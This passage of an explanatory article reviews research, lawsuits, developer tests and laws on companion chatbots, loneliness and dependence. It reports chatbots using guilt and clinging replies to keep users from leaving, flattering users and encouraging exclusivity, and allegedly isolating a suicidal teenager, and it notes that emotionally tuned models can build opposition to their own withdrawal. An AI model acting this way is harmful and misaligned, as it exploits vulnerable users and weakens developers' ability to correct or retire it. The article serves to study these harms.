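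Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked 65 people from each group whether they had continued playing the games or using Replika. Forty game players (62%) and 14 Replika users (22%) had. Twenty-six people were still playing and six were still using Replika, so the games were more habit-forming.

A habit isn't dependence, however, and can be as harmless as doing a crossword over breakfast. The follow-up is good evidence that a typical person who is told to try Replika doesn't become dependent on it, but it is much weaker evidence about rare cases. If one user in 50 became dependent, a group of 78 would contain only one or two of them, and they would barely change the average.

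### When chatbots relieve loneliness

Other experiments have found that companion chatbots do make people less lonely. The results depend a good deal on the alternative, as the comparisons that De Freitas reviews show when set beside the Replika trial:

| Chatbot | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Watching YouTube, journaling or a task-focused assistant | Larger drop with the companion |
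| AI companion | Talking to a human stranger | Similar drop |
| AI companion, texted daily | Texting a randomly assigned human peer daily | Smaller drop with the companion |
| Wellness companion for students, six weeks | No companion | Less loneliness with the companion |
| Replika, three weeks | Word games | No significant difference |

The comparison with a human peer wasn't quite even, because the human pairs had first met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Still, a chatbot can be better than a video and worse than a new acquaintance, so whether it helps someone depends on what they would otherwise have done with the time.

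The timing of the questions matters too. In the experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness each day for a week, but the benefits didn't build up from one day to the next. Guingrich and Graziano used a questionnaire with statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and a ten-minute chat is unlikely to change how people answer those. Both results could be right if chatbots relieve loneliness briefly but leave people about as lonely in general.

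People who already use chatbots may also respond differently from newcomers, which could help explain why giving up AI assistants for two weeks made ChatGPT users slightly less lonely.

### Which comes first, loneliness or use?

Surveys of people who chose to use a companion app are less encouraging than the trials. Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service with chatbots that play characters, and 244 of them donated their chat transcripts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people with few friends and relatives to confide in. The association was strongest for people who mainly wanted companionship.

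An earlier version of the study, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship changed the link between a small social network and low well-being. The result may therefore depend on whether researchers examine the purpose of use or its intensity. Purpose is also hard to measure. Just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but about half described a chatbot as something like a friend or partner, and more than 80% of the donated sessions involved seeking emotional or social support.

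Users who were more willing to share sensitive information with their chatbots also had lower well-being. Stanford HAI calls this striking because confiding in people usually has the opposite effect. But the sensitive topics included emotional distress and suicidal thoughts, and people in distress have more of these to share, so a survey taken at one time can't show whether the chatbot made them feel worse.

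Surveys that follow the same people over time are somewhat more informative. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed the 2,149 adults mentioned above up to four times in a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterward.

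The second finding depended on measuring isolation with a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more no longer predicted feeling less connected. The evidence is therefore stronger for loneliness leading to chatbot use than for the reverse. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

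*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with people. However, the researchers changed one of their two measures of companionship between the surveys. Users first chose a single main purpose for using the chatbots, then later rated several purposes separately, which makes it harder to tell whether their behaviour changed or only the question did.

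### Is it attachment or addiction?

The review led by Impram and Szabo in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that neither attachment nor addiction has been established. Few of the studies above directly measured the signs of disorder the two researchers look for, such as loss of control or continued use despite harm. Someone can spend a lot of time with a chatbot, feel lonely or call it a friend and still live an ordinary life. The MIT and OpenAI questionnaires on dependence and problematic use come closer to measuring these signs, but the rise among the top tenth of users was in average scores, which don't diagnose a disorder. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a separate systematic review, also finds that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder.

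Some people do report such signs. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to a chatbot or feared they were. They described being unable to stop thinking about the chatbot, anxiety when trying to quit, and damage to work or relationships. One person reported chest pain when not chatting. If these accounts are accurate, some of the writers meet the standards Impram and Szabo set. But people who are happy with their chatbots have no reason to post in such discussions, so we can't tell from the posts how common the problem is or whether the chatbot caused it.

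De Freitas disagrees with the review about attachment. In a survey he conducted with colleagues, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about. Only the loss of a pet ranked higher. Users' posts also became sadder after Replika removed erotic role-play. These findings are better evidence of a bond than time spent on the app, because people don't usually mourn an app they merely find useful. De Freitas accepts that the evidence is weakest for the secure base, the part of attachment that gives people confidence to explore the world.

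The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because attachment and dependence are different things. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people who talked to a chatbot about personal matters became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales of "AI dependence" may also mix emotional reliance with practical reliance. A programmer who panics when ChatGPT goes down an hour before a deadline could score highly on craving and withdrawal without being emotionally attached to the chatbot. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes similarly varied definitions, from spending more and more time with an AI system to feeling incomplete without it.

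### Products and people

The choice of product explains some of the remaining disagreement. De Freitas and his colleagues asked Replika users how close they felt to various people and things, and the users ranked only close family above their companion. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Results from ChatGPT, including those of the MIT and OpenAI trial, may therefore not apply to companion apps.

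But people who install Replika are already looking for a companion, and they may bring that attitude with them. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants' views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the generic chatbot, and the two had begun to converge by the third week. This may be why Replika affected Guingrich and Graziano's participants so little, since they hadn't sought it out.

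Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's manner affected attachment, while the MIT and OpenAI trial found no effect on dependence. This difference is harder to explain. One reason may be that Kirk and colleagues steered their versions further apart, whereas the voices in the other trial differed only in their written instructions. The trials also measured different outcomes, and a person who is a little sad when a month of conversations ends may not score any higher on a nine-question scale of dependence.

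### Understanding or warmth

None of these studies tests whether a chatbot that understands people better makes them more or less dependent, and apparently no other study does either. The trials that changed the chatbot's behaviour changed its manner. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), for example, describes a six-week trial in which versions of a chatbot that coached people to be more active differed in how much empathy they expressed. Participants trusted the more empathetic version more, but the researchers found no significant difference in weekly changes in outcomes such as step counts. Eighteen people didn't complete the six weeks, so the trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

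Studies of what users perceive come closer to measuring understanding, but they also didn't check whether the chatbots had understood users correctly. De Freitas and colleagues found that feeling heard explained the relief from loneliness better than the chatbot's conversational performance did. Hwang and colleagues found that companion chatbots had a greater psychological impact on users who credited them with more agency, which includes the ability to think, plan and recognise emotions.

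When OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a more capable model, some users were sad and wanted the old one back. De Freitas reports that this reaction was more likely among those who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner. This is weak evidence that people become attached to something other than ability. Users may have missed the old model's warmth, or just its familiarity.

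## What harms can follow, and how do developers and lawmakers respond?

The best evidence of harm comes from experiments, which have shown that warmth training can make a model less accurate, especially when the user is sad, that relationship-seeking chatbots strengthen attachment, and that a chatbot can delay people who are trying to leave. Evidence of compulsive use and of grief after a model changes comes mostly from users' online posts, which show that both happen but not how often. The most serious claim, that chatbots contributed to the deaths of young users, comes mainly from lawsuits. Misreading people with a mental health diagnosis could also be serious, but the evidence for it so far comes from six such people.

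### Apps that resist a goodbye

Most companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they benefit when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers checked the replies, 200 from each app, for emotional manipulation.

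The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, or 37.4% across the five. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About one in eight manipulative replies described holding the user back, for example by grabbing their wrist. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

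The audit doesn't show that the companies intended these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably act jealous when a user leaves. A model could also have learned clingy farewells from fiction. The user gets the same message either way, but a company that didn't plan the behaviour may not know it needs to remove it.

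To test how manipulative replies affect users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the manipulative replies or a neutral one and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

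| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
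| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

According to the paper's abstract, engagement increased by up to 14 times. The figure is so high because people who got a plain farewell sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

The researchers found that curiosity and anger helped to explain why people kept chatting, but enjoyment did not. They also read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative reply. In three quarters of these, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants were polite, some of them reassuring Jessie as they left.

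Part of the hint's apparent effect may come from what it was compared with. Almost anyone who hears "I want to say one more thing" will ask what it is, even if the speaker is a bank clerk. The experiment did not test a friendly, non-manipulative question, which might have kept people just as long.

These results show that a chatbot can delay a new user's departure by a minute or so, which is far short of making anyone dependent. The hint doesn't seem to require a bond to work, since in another experiment, with 1,160 people, it was equally effective after five minutes of conversation and after 15. It is unclear how the same tactics affect someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year.

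De Freitas has since suggested that they would work better on that person. He argues that a companion that acts hurt makes users feel responsible for it, so leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need them. This is still a prediction. Guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed in the experiment with Jessie, although participants had only 15 minutes to grow fond of it.

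Unhappy customers may not stop the practice either. Many people disliked it when the chatbot claimed to exist only for them or described grabbing their arm. But the hint, which kept people chatting longest, made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral farewell did.

### Grief after an update

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. De Freitas and colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Users said their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

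Among the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". Using these terms doesn't establish a diagnosis, and people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably keener on it than most users. An unpopular update also attracts people who post only to complain, so different people may have been posting before and after it. De Freitas doesn't know how much of the reaction reflects the apps' design and how much reflects the users, who may, for example, have fewer friends offline.

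People can feel this kind of grief without being dependent. The widower who enjoys a nightly chat but sleeps well when the service is down could still be upset if the company permanently changed the chatbot's personality, and he would have no say in the change and little chance to prepare. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that users get no closure when a companion changes or shuts down, and that no platform has deliberately designed a way to end these relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to a product's withdrawal as a potentially harmful trait of companions, though it presents the links between traits and harms as hypotheses for others to test.

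### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, according to the timeline in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

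Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business. Many also objected to having no choice, and Lai thinks this helped turn private disappointment into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and they may exaggerate because people write such posts for an audience.

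Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them into categories. Wu found a similar mixture, including users who valued a relationship built up over time and users who thought the replacement wasn't good enough.

It is hard to say how many people minded the retirement of GPT-4o. When OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But free users couldn't choose it, so the share was higher among people who had the option, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's several hundred million users is still several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users who didn't want to lose the model tried to recreate it.

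It is also unclear what users had lost. They called the newer models cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no published study had yet measured the claims behind the protest. The same paper cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern in itself. The concern is reasonable if a developer ever needs to withdraw a dangerous model, although customers often complain about discontinued products, and complaints alone are not a sign of manipulation. OpenAI reversed its decision within days, when the reasons for withdrawing the model were much less urgent.

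### Deaths and lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleges that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* drew him into an emotional and sexualised relationship and encouraged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish what caused the death.

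Families in other states brought similar suits, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant that had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle several of the cases, including Garcia's, without a court deciding who was right.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o became their son's closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. Both accounts of the chats could be true, since a model that usually recommends a helpline can still give a dangerous answer later in the same conversation.

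In some of these cases the quoted chatbot messages are appalling, but no one can tell from the chat logs what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. Someone who is already suicidal may talk to a chatbot more because of that. The same problem makes surveys of lonely users hard to interpret. A court can still hold a company responsible for a badly designed product without deciding how much chatbots affect suicide in general.

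Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than a billion dollars, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The bankruptcy followed lawsuits over the deaths of minors, but it isn't a finding of liability. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to a sale of users' conversations. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will continue and user data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

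A paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London lists possible outcomes of emotional relationships with chatbots. They include addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm, along with benefits such as short-term relief from loneliness. Because the paper draws on existing research, it can show that concerns recur across many studies, but it can't establish causation where those studies didn't. Futurism covered the paper in October 2026 in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026). The headline says chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms, but the article says only that extensive use "can be linked" to the harmful outcomes.

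### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test of whether a model encourages unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) The model is given difficult conversations, and a second language model checks whether its replies break OpenAI's policy. If a user wrote that she had cancelled dinner with a friend to keep chatting, the reply "I'm so glad you chose me" would presumably fail.

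The score, the share of replies that don't break the policy, rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the first score was bound to be low and doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies encouraged dependence. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety review before a release.

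Newer tests score whole conversations. In a test from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (August 2026), a simulated user tries over several messages to draw the model into breaking the policy, and the score covers every message the model writes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.989 for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the two largely comparable, and it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users.

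The scores look closer than they are because they count single messages. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 3.9% of its messages and its predecessor in 1.1%. If every message carried the same independent risk, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.961²⁰), compared with 20% for the older model. The true figures should be lower because failures probably cluster in a few conversations, and real users are rarely as persistent as these simulated ones. But people who are becoming dependent have long conversations, so the share of conversations with a failure would measure their risk better than the share of messages.

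Other scores come from separate tests and aren't comparable with these. On difficult cases involving under-18s, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921, with no significant change from earlier models. The voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 on prompts written to provoke failures, according to OpenAI, while the older voice mode scored 0.72.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also trains it not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. The card reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in the tests for under-18s. OpenAI writes the policy, picks the test cases and supplies the judge, so outside tests are a useful check.

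### INTIMA

One such test is *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face. They started from 53 Reddit posts in which people described their relationship with a chatbot, and identified 31 behaviours to test, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They then had three language models write example messages for each behaviour, which produced 368 prompts.

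A judge model labels each reply. It counts flattery, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking and hints that the chatbot is better than people as reinforcing companionship, and it counts pointing the user towards other people, admitting limits and refusing to pose as a person as maintaining boundaries. In reply to a user who felt that only the chatbot truly understood her, o3-mini promised to be there "anytime", while Claude said it was glad to help and encouraged her to look after her human relationships too.

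All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts were designed to invite this kind of reply. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) points out that the original study also relied on one judge and one reply per prompt. The later study used three judges, and all three gave different labels from one another in only about 1.6% of cases.

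INTIMA labels follow-up questions as a way of keeping users in the conversation when the questions go beyond what the user needs to know. But the better reply to the birthday message ends with a question because the answer would show whether the sister meant any harm. A judge has to decide whether a question is meant to understand the user or to keep her talking, and the wording may be identical in both cases. A model trained to score well could learn to ask fewer questions and so understand users less well.

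A more basic limit of INTIMA and OpenAI's tests is that they measure the model's conduct, not what happens to the user. Even if a model recommends the cancelled dinner every time, the user might still stay home. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 21% of the people who talked to deliberately distant chatbots wanted them more while liking them less, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. No one seems to have checked whether models with better scores leave fewer people dependent, though it is reasonable to expect this of a model that never encourages exclusivity.

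### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot act, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service bots, so it could apply to general assistants as well as companion apps. People injured by a violation can sue. China's rules on human-like AI interaction, which took effect in July 2026, address dependence much more directly.

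| Law | Dependence | Crisis response | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | No direct rule | Operators must have and publish a protocol for suicidal users, including referral to crisis services | Reminders every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human; limits on sexual content |
| China, rules on human-like interaction | Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, must remind them after two hours of continuous use, and may not obstruct them when they leave | Providers must intervene when a user appears to be in danger | No virtual partners or relatives |
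| European Union, AI Act | No direct rule, but a ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | No specific rule | A ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age |

An early version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. The final act would do little to stop an app from telling an adult user that it can't live without her. China's ban on obstructing users when they leave seems to apply to the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues documented, though that depends largely on whether regulators treat guilt-tripping as obstruction.

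The EU's AI Act has banned manipulation since February 2025, and since August 2026 it has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. The ban covers only manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so 80 extra seconds of chat would be very unlikely to qualify. Italy has instead acted under data protection law, fining Replika's parent company €5 million in 2025. Boles reports that the app remains banned there.

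The United States appears to have no federal statute specifically on companion chatbots. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children. Senators have proposed banning AI companions for minors. New York law requires a protocol for suicidal users and reminders that the chatbot isn't human, for adults as well as children.

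Most of these rules, like the developers' tests, concern what a chatbot does. A reminder every three hours is easy to verify, but someone who talks to a chatbot for only 20 minutes a day would never see it, even if she had stopped calling her sister.

### Support that people would lose

Restrictions can also take away something people value, and a teenager who loses a companion chatbot under a ban won't necessarily find a friend or therapist to replace it. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, and the users can't know what would have happened without the app. The same difficulty applies to the lawsuits, so it would be inconsistent to take one kind of account seriously and dismiss the other.

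Protective measures can also cause distress. After an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors, Replika changed its chatbot, and users grieved, including many adults outside Italy. *"Death" of a Chatbot* predicts that new protections will make such endings more common. A user who has just written something painful to a model she trusts may feel rebuffed when the service moves her to a different one, even if the second model gives safer advice.

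De Freitas suggests keeping the features that support people, such as constant availability, validation and empathic replies, and removing those that destabilise or exploit them, such as abrupt updates and guilt appeals. The case against guilt appeals is strong, because they serve the company and users don't seem to enjoy them. The case for keeping validation is less clear. It helps make a chatbot comforting, but the experiments on warmth training suggest that a validating chatbot can also agree with false claims.

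OpenAI responded to users who missed GPT-4o by letting them choose a friendlier tone and adjust the warmth of newer models. This respects adults' preferences, but it also lets the people most drawn to a warm chatbot turn the warmth up, and they may include those most likely to become dependent on it.
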